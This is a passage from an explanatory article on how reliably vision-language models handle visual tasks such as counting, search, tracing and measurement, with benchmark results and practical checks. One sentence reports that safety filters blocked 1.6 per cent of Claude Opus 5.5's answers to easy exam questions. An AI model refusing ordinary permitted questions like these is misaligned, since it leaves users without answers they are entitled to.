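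Every model answered every feature search correctly, and its effort did not increase as letters were added. In the conjunction search, GPT-5.5 used 4.98 more tokens for each added letter when the target was present, or about 139 more for 32 letters than for 4, without being told to work harder on crowded pictures. At 32 letters it was right 98 per cent of the time, while the older GPT-4o and o4-mini had fallen to 50 and 54 per cent, about the same as guessing.

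Most of the extra tokens that GPT-5.5 uses on a crowded picture probably go into searching it rather than reading small letters. When Wick mildly blurred the letters and left the layout and colours as they were, the model used no more tokens than it did on the sharp letters.

Claude Opus 4.8, which ran with adaptive thinking, typically used about five tokens on a picture in the colour searches, hardly more than the one-word answer needs. Its accuracy on 32-letter conjunctions was also 98 per cent. In the next experiment, all the letters were black and the target was a T among Ls. When there was no T, GPT-5.5 used about 80 tokens for 4 letters and 422 for 32, and it still made a few mistakes at 32 letters. Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens and made no mistakes. Answering these pictures without thinking was the correct choice for Opus 4.8 under the decision rule.

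Opus 4.8 did much worse on pictures of short bars. When all the bars were vertical and the question was whether any was tilted, it was right on only 51 of 100 pictures and reported a nonexistent tilted bar in the other 49. When all the bars were tilted and the question was whether any was vertical, it was right on 96 of 100. It barely deliberated in either case. GPT-5.5 made no errors on either question, but it used a median of 241 tokens to rule out a tilted bar and 69 to rule out a vertical one. People quickly find a tilted bar among vertical ones, so they would expect that search to be the easier one.

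The comparison doesn't prove that more thinking would have kept Opus 4.8 from failing, because the two models differ in much more than how long they think. Wick recommends repeating the test with fixed amounts of thinking, which would settle this if the same model took it at several levels. The paper also doesn't give Opus 4.8's effort level. The question's wording changed between the two bar tasks, from "tilted" to "vertical", which could have influenced the answers.

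Token counts are an imperfect measure of effort because they also depend on how wordy a model's training has made it. Only the slopes can therefore be compared between models, and part of a slope may come from the model writing more about busier pictures. The tests used simple letters and bars, and newer models have replaced both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Wick also ran many significance tests without correcting for their number, although the main effects are large enough to survive a correction.

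One of the paper's conclusions holds for only some of the searches. In the conjunction search, GPT-5.5's effort rose faster when the target was present (4.98 tokens per letter) than when it was absent (2.94), whereas people slow down more when it is absent. Wick suggests that the models either put their effort into confirming a target they have found or stop early once they lean towards answering "no". But in the search for a T among Ls, GPT-5.5's effort rose faster when the target was absent (12.5 tokens per letter) than when it was present (3.8), as it does in people.

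Counting was the one task where Opus 4.8 clearly did some thinking. The models had to count one to four Ts among Ls. GPT-5.5 gave the exact number on 99.3 per cent of the pictures and Opus 4.8 on 96.7 per cent. On the most crowded pictures, GPT-5.5 used more than 1,000 tokens, roughly ten times as many as Opus 4.8. Whether the extra 2.6 points of accuracy justify the extra tokens depends on how serious a wrong count would be.

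Other models don't think longer when a picture gets harder. In *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) built a set of picture questions with varying amounts and kinds of irrelevant content. Adding such content lowered accuracy but did not lengthen the reasoning. Irrelevant text also makes language models less accurate, but it makes them reason for longer. A short chain of thought therefore doesn't show that a picture was easy.

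### Training a model to choose

Developers can train a model to choose between a short and a long answer. In *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models*, Lin, Chi and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make DualMindVLM. They had noticed that ordinary models already write longer answers to mathematics problems than to questions about what a picture shows, so they had the original model answer each training question eight times. They labelled a question "fast" if the answers averaged fewer than 100 tokens and "slow" if they averaged more than 200, and dropped questions that the model always or never got right. About 37,500 questions remained, split almost evenly between fast and slow.

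They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones. The model wrote eight answers to each question. Four had to begin with the phrase that matched the label, "Short Thinking:" or "Long Thinking:", and the model chose the phrase for the other four. An answer earned one point for being correct, plus one point for beginning with the matching phrase or half a point for beginning with the other. Without the labels, the model soon stopped using the long mode.

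Lin and colleagues tested the finished model in the fast mode only, in the slow mode only, and with a free choice between the two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six tests. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the expected score if the mode were chosen at random, with the slow mode picked just often enough to use as many tokens as the model used when choosing freely.

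| Test | Always fast | Always slow | Model chooses | Coin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics) | 71.8 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| MMStar (general) | 64.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMBench (general) | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| ScienceQA (science) | 86.1 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 83.1 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 83.7 |

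On MathVista, the fast mode used 76 tokens on average, the slow mode 221 and the model's own choice 184. To match that 184-token average, a random choice between the modes would have to pick the slow mode (184 − 76) ÷ (221 − 76) = 74 per cent of the time, which gives an expected accuracy of 71.8 + 0.74 × 3.9 = 74.7 per cent.

The model's choice of mode beat a coin flip by 0.9 points on MathVista and by 0.4 or less on the other tests. Thinking longer helped so little on these tests that even a perfect choice between the modes might not have gained much. The labels may also have limited the gain, because they record how long the original model's answers usually were, and some of those answers may have been longer than necessary. Both modes reason only in words, without looking at the picture again, which Lin and colleagues name as a limitation for questions about fine detail.

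Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, tested more directly whether the extra length was needed. They divided a model's response into a description of the picture, reasoning about the description, and the answer, then checked on 1,000 random questions which stages Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could do without. Using only its own description, without the picture or a reasoning stage, it answered 36.7 per cent correctly. When told to answer immediately from the picture, it got 32.1 per cent right. Some of these may have been lucky guesses.

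One of their examples shows how unneeded reasoning can go wrong. Asked the colour of the bags to the right of a man, the model repeatedly wrote "wait" as it reconsidered which man and which bags the question meant, then wrongly answered red.

Huang and colleagues trained models to choose among three formats: all three stages, description and answer, or the answer alone. A correct answer earns 1 point in the full format, 1.3 with a description and 1.5 alone. A wrong answer earns 0, −0.3 or −0.5. If the model is right with probability *p*<sub>d</sub> when it answers alone, its expected reward is

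1.5 *p*<sub>d</sub> − 0.5 (1 − *p*<sub>d</sub>) = 2 *p*<sub>d</sub> − 0.5.

In the full format, the expected reward is the probability of being right, *p*<sub>f</sub>. The answer alone therefore has a higher expected reward when its own probability of being right, *p*<sub>d</sub>, is greater than (*p*<sub>f</sub> + 0.5) ÷ 2. If the full format is right 90 per cent of the time, the answer alone has to be right more than 70 per cent of the time.

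Training fixes how this decision rule weighs accuracy against response length. The reward is higher for the short answer even if it is almost 20 points less accurate, and a separate penalty applies to responses over 300 tokens. Someone for whom errors are serious can't change that weighting afterwards. Huang and colleagues also had to add a temporary bonus for using the rarer formats, which was gradually phased out during training. Without the bonus, the model ended up giving only direct answers.

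On OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures, the trained four-billion-parameter model scored 85.6 per cent using 59 tokens per question, while the version that always thinks at length scored 81.3 per cent using 477. The ordinary version, which doesn't think at length, scored 84.8 per cent using 45 tokens, so most of the gain came from thinking less rather than from choosing well when to think. On MathVista, the trained model used 72 per cent fewer tokens than the thinking version and scored 2.7 points lower.

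### Reading the need to think from inside the model

It may be possible to predict from a model's internal activations, before it writes anything, whether reasoning will help it answer a question. In *Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?* (ICML 2026), Bi, Song and colleagues first measured, for each question, whether reasoning improved the answer and how few tokens were enough for a correct one. They then trained simple probes to predict both from the activations of InternVL and Qwen3-VL models. The probes often succeeded, and both were easier to predict in models trained to reason than in ordinary ones.

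Bi and colleagues also tested whether the models use these signals. They traced the signals to a small number of attention heads, components that each control which tokens the model draws on. Adjusting certain heads in the lower layers changed the length of the output with little loss of accuracy. Adjusting others in the higher layers shifted the balance between careful looking and abstract reasoning, and raised accuracy by 5.3 per cent in the best case.

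Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Think Once*, built a method, YOTO, that uses internal signals to decide when to think:

1. The model answers directly up to four times, and a probe estimates the probability that each answer is right. YOTO adds up the probabilities of matching answers and stops when one answer reaches a total of 2. Each probability is below 1, so this takes at least three matching answers.
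2. If no answer reaches 2, the model reasons at length once. Another probe keeps estimating the chance that this reasoning will end in the right answer.
3. If that chance falls below 11.8 per cent, YOTO abandons the reasoning and has the model answer directly up to four more times.

The cut-off in step 3 comes from the same kind of calculation as the decision rule. Let *p* be the chance that the reasoning will succeed, *A* the loss from abandoning reasoning that would have succeeded and *B* the loss from continuing reasoning that will fail. Abandoning is better when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *A*, or when *p* is less than *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*). A cut-off of 11.8 per cent corresponds to *A* being about 7.5 times as large as *B*.

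On the 3,040 problems of MathVision, YOTO raised the accuracy of a two-billion-parameter Qwen model to 57.3 per cent, from 40.1 with ordinary thinking. Much of that gain came from answering repeatedly, since a simple majority vote over eight direct answers scored 54.5. YOTO used 54,000 tokens per problem, compared with 22,600 for ordinary thinking, and scored 53.0 when Tan and colleagues limited it to the smaller budget. Ordinary thinking scored so low partly because the small model often got stuck, and finished its reasoning on fewer than two thirds of the problems.

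Tan and colleagues compared ways to judge a quick answer. Weighting each answer by the model's apparent confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words, gained at most 0.6 points over a simple majority vote, while the probe gained up to 4.8. They explain that a short answer remains fluent and confident even when the model has misread the picture, but the model's internal numbers still reflect some of the uncertainty. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe rated the right one higher 82 per cent of the time. The probe requires access to those internal numbers, so users of closed models cannot use it.

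### More words or more pixels

A model can look longer by reasoning more in words or by taking in more detail from the picture, and the decision rule needs separate error rates for each. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on the same questions with few or many image tokens, and with or without chains of thought. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly.

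| Test | Quick answer | More image tokens | Chain of thought | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details) | 59.2 | 82.7 | 58.1 | 82.7 |
| MathVerse (geometry) | 54.1 | 56.2 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| DynaMath (mathematics) | 39.8 | 42.2 | 70.6 | 71.8 |
| VLMs-are-Biased (altered pictures) | 4.2 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 10.8 |

More image tokens helped the model find small details, and chains of thought helped it with mathematics. Neither helped much with Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, such as animals with an extra leg, where the model mostly gave the usual count. Asking the model to draw a box around each leg before answering raised its score at the higher resolution from 8.1 to 29.8 per cent. The same step lowered the score of the other model, InternVL3.5-8B, from 10.5 to 7.2 per cent, because its boxes were usually wrong.

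Ding and colleagues then chose the kind of extra effort separately for each question. The model got more image tokens if it had failed to locate the relevant object, and a chain of thought if it couldn't answer from a correct written description. On MathVerse this scored 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for the best single setting used for every question, and took about half the tokens. Accuracy fell to 56.0 per cent when the same questions got the wrong kind of effort.

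But this method used the answer key to tell where the model had failed, and its token counts left out the test questions. For real use, Ding and colleagues tried to predict the failures from signals that take little compute, such as whether the quick answer matched the answer the model gave without the picture. They scored the predictions as YOTO scored its probe, where 50 per cent is guessing. The predictions scored 74 per cent for failures to locate an object in the V* test, 60 for failures to reason correctly about a geometry problem, and 50 for errors in copying down what a diagram showed. Misread pictures cause many of the errors that reasoning fails to correct, and by these measures they are the hardest to predict.

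### Fast and slow parts built in

Some systems avoid the decision by using a fast part and a slow part together. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes such a design and borrows the names System 1 and System 2 for it. The fast part, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, identifies the objects around the car by combining data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The slow part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual situations from the camera images.

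Both parts feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes beside it are clear, the fast part may find nothing in the way, while the vision-language model can recognize the danger and prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* gives two reasons for not relying on a vision-language model alone: it is too slow for real-time control, and it lacks spatial awareness. Waymo gives no measurements for either, but the first can be checked roughly. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres every second, so it would cover 7 to 70 metres during a reply that takes between half a second and five seconds, the range Roitman gives for language models.

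The second reason is consistent with the errors on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where models treated things that overlapped in a flat picture as if they were lined up in space. Lidar measures the scene's shape in three dimensions, so the fast part doesn't have to work out depth from a picture.

The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them, with the same division between fast and slow parts. A separate system in the car then checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that risks a collision. The system can check each quick decision because a program can test a path without planning it again. A count of mugs is harder to check because the obvious way to do so is to count them again.

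## Which visual tasks a system can be trusted with

When no program can easily check an answer, users have to decide which kinds of answer to accept unchecked. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied how experienced fire commanders make decisions under time pressure, worked on the same problem for people's quick judgements. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, but they agreed on most points.

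### When a quick judgement deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting a quick judgement. The situation must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Some nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they had noticed, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A trader's hunch about a share fails the first condition. If public information could predict how the share will do, the price would already reflect it, so years of experience don't make the hunch more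 reliable. People can't tell a skilled hunch from a lucky guess by how sure they feel, and fluent wording doesn't show whether a model's answer is sound.

Most questions about a photograph meet the first condition because the picture contains the evidence needed to answer them. In a photograph of 23 mugs in a kitchen, for example, the kettle and plates are reliable signs of the room, and all the mugs are visible. An exception is a question about a detail that never reached the model, such as the colour of a handle that disappeared when the software shrank the picture.

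The second condition holds only partly. Training gives a model a lot of practice, but the feedback can teach it the wrong cue. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and who checked them by feeling patients' tongues. The hunches kept coming true because he did not wash his hands and was spreading the disease. A model that answers "two" to every question about a bird's legs gets similarly misleading feedback. Nearly every bird in its training pictures has two legs, so the answer is almost always right whether or not the model has used the picture. The quick answer can therefore be trusted only for ordinary birds.

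For crowded pictures, Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, reliable cues and practice with feedback, aren't enough, because the task also has to be possible in one look. People count things from early childhood, the cues are perfectly reliable, and a recount gives immediate feedback, but nobody learns to count 23 scattered mugs at a glance. Similarly, extra training didn't make GPT-4o find a digit by its shape as easily as by its colour.

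Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others, and that neither they nor the people watching them can easily tell which parts are which. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors who are expert at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a vision model that correctly names every object on a shelf may still miscount the mugs, so it makes more sense to trust a system with particular tasks than to trust it in general.

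### One try and every try

Experts who judge the same case twice often reach different conclusions. A simple formula always gives the same result for the same data, and Kahneman and Klein consider this consistency a main reason formulas often outperform experts when the cues are weak. Vision-language models lack this consistency and can answer the same question about a picture correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

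Most benchmark scores are pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on one try. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the share it solves on all *k* tries. If a model answers a question six times and gets five answers right, its pass@1 on that question is 5 ÷ 6 = 83 per cent. Of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers, five include only correct answers, so its pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15 = 33 per cent.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both measures. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, put together 544 easy questions, 316 with pictures. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

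The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, wording or layout but require the same skill. Four people answered each original without calculators, web search or AI, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four people got its original right. People typically needed about a minute for an original in the visual categories.

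Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest score, called the family score here, is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. The table gives results, in per cent, for eight of the models at the highest effort tested. The last two columns give the family score, first for questions on arithmetic, sorting and following exact rules, then for questions on counting objects and reading colours, text, charts and arrows in pictures.

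| Model | One try | Family score | Family score, maths and rules | Family score, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |
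| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

The top five models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on one try, but their family scores averaged 85.8 per cent. Small differences on one try became large ones, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and 29.4 on the family score. Part of that gap comes from refusals, since safety filters blocked 1.6 per cent of Opus 5.5's answers. If refusals and other failures to answer counted as correct, its family score would be 67.4 per cent.

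These scores probably understate how well models do on everyday easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a panel of five, later seven, got it wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after question collection ended, so most of the questions did not target those models' mistakes. However, newer models may share weaknesses with older ones.

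The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. On a single try, people got 90.8 per cent of the originals right, which is lower than the top five models' scores on the whole set. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often one person would get all 16 answers in a family right. They did find that people and models struggle with different things. Across a larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on the visual ones, which were the hardest for models.

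### Mistakes that repeat

GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2 per cent of its answers wrong. If those mistakes had fallen at random, its chance of getting 16 answers in a row right would have been 0.978<sup>16</sup>, or 70 per cent. Its family score was instead 92.4 per cent because most of its mistakes fell on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time.

Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again would therefore catch few of its errors. From Kelly and colleagues' figures, it has a 2.2 per cent chance of failing a question on a single try and a 2.1 per cent chance of failing it four times out of four. So when it gives a wrong answer, three more tries would all be wrong more than nine times in ten. The same calculation gives about 60 to 70 per cent for the other models in the top five and about 52 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18. Repeat runs would catch more errors than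 these figures suggest if the wrong answers differed from one another, since disagreement is also a sign of error. The researchers do not report how often the answers differed.

A correct answer about one picture is also weak evidence that a model will answer correctly about a similar one. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family of four similar questions, it usually got only one of the four wrong. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which drew wrong answers in 78 of 108 runs. The other three drew only 11 wrong answers in total, and the researchers had checked all four for ambiguity. Someone who tests a model on one sample photograph before giving it a thousand others could easily miss this kind of weakness.

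Hedging isn't a reliable sign of a mistake either. Claude models hedged or offered alternatives on 39 per cent of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14 per cent for Google's models and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not look for hedging in correct answers, so models may hedge at least as often when they are right.

### Visual errors and extra reasoning

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it classified 73 per cent of them as misreadings of a picture. Mistakes about a position, direction or path made up 31 per cent of all wrong answers, and miscounts made up 23 per cent. Because Fable 5.2 was one of the models under test, the researchers had Gemini 4 Carbon repeat the sorting, and it classified 72 per cent as misreadings.

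Models miscounted in 303 cases, and in 173 of them the answer was a near miss, typically off by one. A user is unlikely to notice such an error, because "twenty-two" is as believable as "twenty-three". Sixteen per cent of all failures involved partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, models answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, much as they did with the altered birds and illusions.

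More reasoning helped least with the visual questions. Going from low effort to the highest setting raised the family score by an average of 29.7 points on logical deduction and 28.5 on following strict instructions, but by 2.0 on arrows and pointers and 1.9 on counting objects. The logical deduction figure comes from just two families, and the other three come from at least 11 each.

Individual models can differ greatly from the average. On the vision questions, the highest effort setting raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's family score from 35.9 to 55.7 per cent, but lowered Gemini 4 Hydrogen's from 62.1 to 47.9. So a user can't assume that the highest setting is the safest for questions about pictures. Tools might have helped more than extra words, as they did with the biologists' images, but this exam did not allow them.

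### What an accuracy figure can hide

Even a model with a very good score can make mistakes when a job involves many questions. Suppose a model is right 98 per cent of the time and a shop asks it 100 independent questions about its stock photographs. On average two answers will be wrong, and all 100 will be right about 13 per cent of the time (0.98<sup>100</sup>). To get all 100 right 95 per cent of the time, the shop would need a model that makes about one mistake in every 1,950 questions.

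The calculation assumes that every question has the same small risk of error. In practice, some batches contain several hard pictures and others none. The average is still two mistakes per batch, but the mistakes cluster in fewer batches, so more batches have no mistakes.

A model can also have high accuracy and still fail at the task it is used for. Suppose a factory photographs 1,000 parts, 10 of which have a visible defect. A model that finds five of the defective parts and correctly passes all 990 good ones is 99.5 per cent accurate, yet it misses half the defects. A program that passed every part without analysing the photographs would be 99 per cent accurate.

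This pattern is realistic, since the small models that searched for a plain yellow cube among textured ones often missed the cube when it was present but rarely reported it when it was absent.

Suppose the model also flags 10 good parts by mistake. Its accuracy drops to 98.5 per cent, below the 99 per cent of the program that never looks, although the model is far more useful. An inspector who checks the 15 flagged parts finds five defects. The five missed defects are among the other 985 parts, and a random check of 100 of those would find about half a defect on average. Instead of a single accuracy figure, the factory needs the share of defects the model finds and the share of good parts it wrongly flags.

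The factory also needs enough defects in its test. Finding five out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a model misses fewer than one defect in 20, the factory would have to test it on about 60 defects, and the model would have to find them all. At one defect per 100 parts, that would take about 6,000 ordinary photographs, so it is more practical to collect defective parts on purpose.

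### What developers tell users

Anthropic warns that Claude's counts may be approximate, especially with large numbers of small objects. Amazon also warns about large numbers of small objects for its Nova models. Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates as approximate too, and advises users to verify them. It says Claude may make mistakes with pictures that are blurry, rotated or smaller than 200 pixels, and tells users not to rely on it for work that requires perfect precision unless a person oversees it.

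OpenAI lists other weaknesses, including upside-down text, panoramic photographs, and graphs that distinguish their lines by colour or by solid and dashed strokes. The weakness with graphs matters for tracing, because a viewer has to tell lines apart to stay on the right one where they cross.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an "original" setting that allows up to 30,000 patches. The 4,000 by 3,000 pixel kitchen photograph needs 125 × 94 = 11,750, so the software doesn't shrink it and the doubtful mug handle stays 40 pixels across. The "high" setting allows only 2,500 patches, so the software would shrink the photograph. Keeping the detail makes the handle readable in principle, but it doesn't help with overlapping mugs or binding errors.

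Google's developer guide *Image understanding* says additional training has made Gemini models more accurate at detecting objects and at segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to which object. Detection should help with counting, because a model that has drawn a box around every mug only has to count the boxes. But the model can still miss a mug or draw one box around two.

None of this guidance includes error rates. Anthropic's warnings apply equally to models as different as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so a user can't tell from them how much safer a newer model is. The warnings are most useful for deciding what to test.

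Position needs its own test, because models find it hard to keep track of where things are once something moves. *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, describes SpaceCast-Bench, a Zhejiang University benchmark with 3,862 questions about 182 real indoor scenes. A model sees a room, reads about a change, such as a bed moving 1.5 metres north, and has to work out where things are relative to one another afterwards. Some questions require noticing that one object rests on another, so that moving a book also moves the cup on top of it.

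The best of 21 models answered 58.0 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 87.2 per cent for people and 25.9 per cent for guessing. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently improve their scores. Giving them the positions, sizes and orientations of the objects as text raised the closed models' scores by an average of 30.7 points. This suggests that much of their difficulty is in extracting the room's layout from the picture, and that they can often answer correctly once they have it. The models named in the article include Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

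### Medical images

The developers are most cautious about medical scans. Anthropic says Claude can analyse general medical images but was not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CT or MRI. OpenAI calls its models unsuitable for specialized images such as CT scans and tells users not to rely on them for medical advice. Amazon advises against using its models to interpret complex diagnostic scans.

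A high score on a medical benchmark is not enough to set these warnings aside. Asadi and colleagues' small text-only model outscored radiologists on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays, so a medical score needs to come with the score the same model gets without the images. As in the factory, if only a few scans in a thousand show a disease, a system can be right about almost every patient and still miss many of the ill ones. A hospital would need to know what share of diseased scans the system finds and what share of healthy ones it wrongly flags, measured on the kind of scan the hospital intends to use.

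Neither figure would show what happens when a doctor works with the system. That depends on whether the doctor notices the system's mistakes, which is an issue in human review generally.

### Matching the check to the error

Load tests, repeat runs, changed details and human review catch different kinds of mistake. A load test adds items to a picture while keeping the question the same, which catches mistakes caused by crowding. The test should include pictures at least as crowded as any the system will process in use. Half of the pictures should lack the target, because otherwise the test can't reveal a model that leans towards "present" or "absent".

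Asking the same question several times catches unstable answers, which are common in smaller models and at low effort. For mistakes that a model makes every time, such as answering "two legs" for every bird, it can work better to change the decisive detail in the picture and see whether the answer changes. This test can show that the answer depends on the relevant part of the picture, but not that the answer is right.

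Human review can catch any kind of mistake a person can see, but it becomes less reliable over time. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge. An inspector who has seen the model pass several hundred good parts in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one. One remedy is to occasionally slip parts with known defects into the stream. The share that gets through is the combined miss rate of the model and the inspector.

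It also helps to show the reviewer the evidence behind the answer. To check an answer of "23 mugs", the reviewer has to count them again, but if the photograph has a number printed beside each mug, they only have to look for mugs with no number or two numbers. A marked photograph of the protein gel would likewise have shown at once that the measurement started from the printed label instead of the spot.

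Klein's premortem can help a team decide what to test. The members imagine that their project has failed badly and take two minutes to write down why, which tends to bring out doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. A factory team might write that the new lamps cast shadows that look like scratches, or that two parts sometimes overlap on the belt. The team then puts together a set of test pictures for each problem.

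The table applies the checks to seven kinds of visual task. Humanity's First Exam has no separate category for naming objects, searching a display or measuring, so those rows use results from the narrower experiments described earlier. Several of those experiments tested models that newer ones have replaced, so a current model may do better than the rows show.

| Task | What the evidence supports | Check to add |
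|---|---|---|
| Naming a scene or a common object | Dependable for clear, ordinary pictures. Weaker for silhouettes, closely related species and altered versions of familiar things. | Change the detail that should decide the answer. |
| Finding one feature | Dependable for a distinctive colour. Less so for other features: Claude Opus 4.8 reported a tilted bar in 49 of 100 pictures that had none. | Load test for the particular feature, including pictures without it. |
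| Finding a combination of features | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98 per cent of the time with 32 letters. Small models came close to guessing in large displays. | Load test up to the most crowded picture expected. |
| Counting | Good for a few separate objects. Often off by one with more, and poor when similar objects overlap. | Repeat runs and numbered objects. Human review if the exact number matters. |
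| Confirming absence | A "no" is weak evidence in a crowded picture, because models lean towards "present" in some displays and "absent" in others. | Overlapping crops of the whole picture, and a load test with the target added to some pictures. |
| Tracing a line or path | Little support for trusting an answer. Errors of position, direction or path are the largest group in Humanity's First Exam. | A second run that starts from the other end, then human review. |
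| Fine measurement | Useful mainly with tools. The best model on VIALS-AA solved 64 per cent of the questions about biology images on all three tries. | Human review of a picture that shows which points the program measured. |
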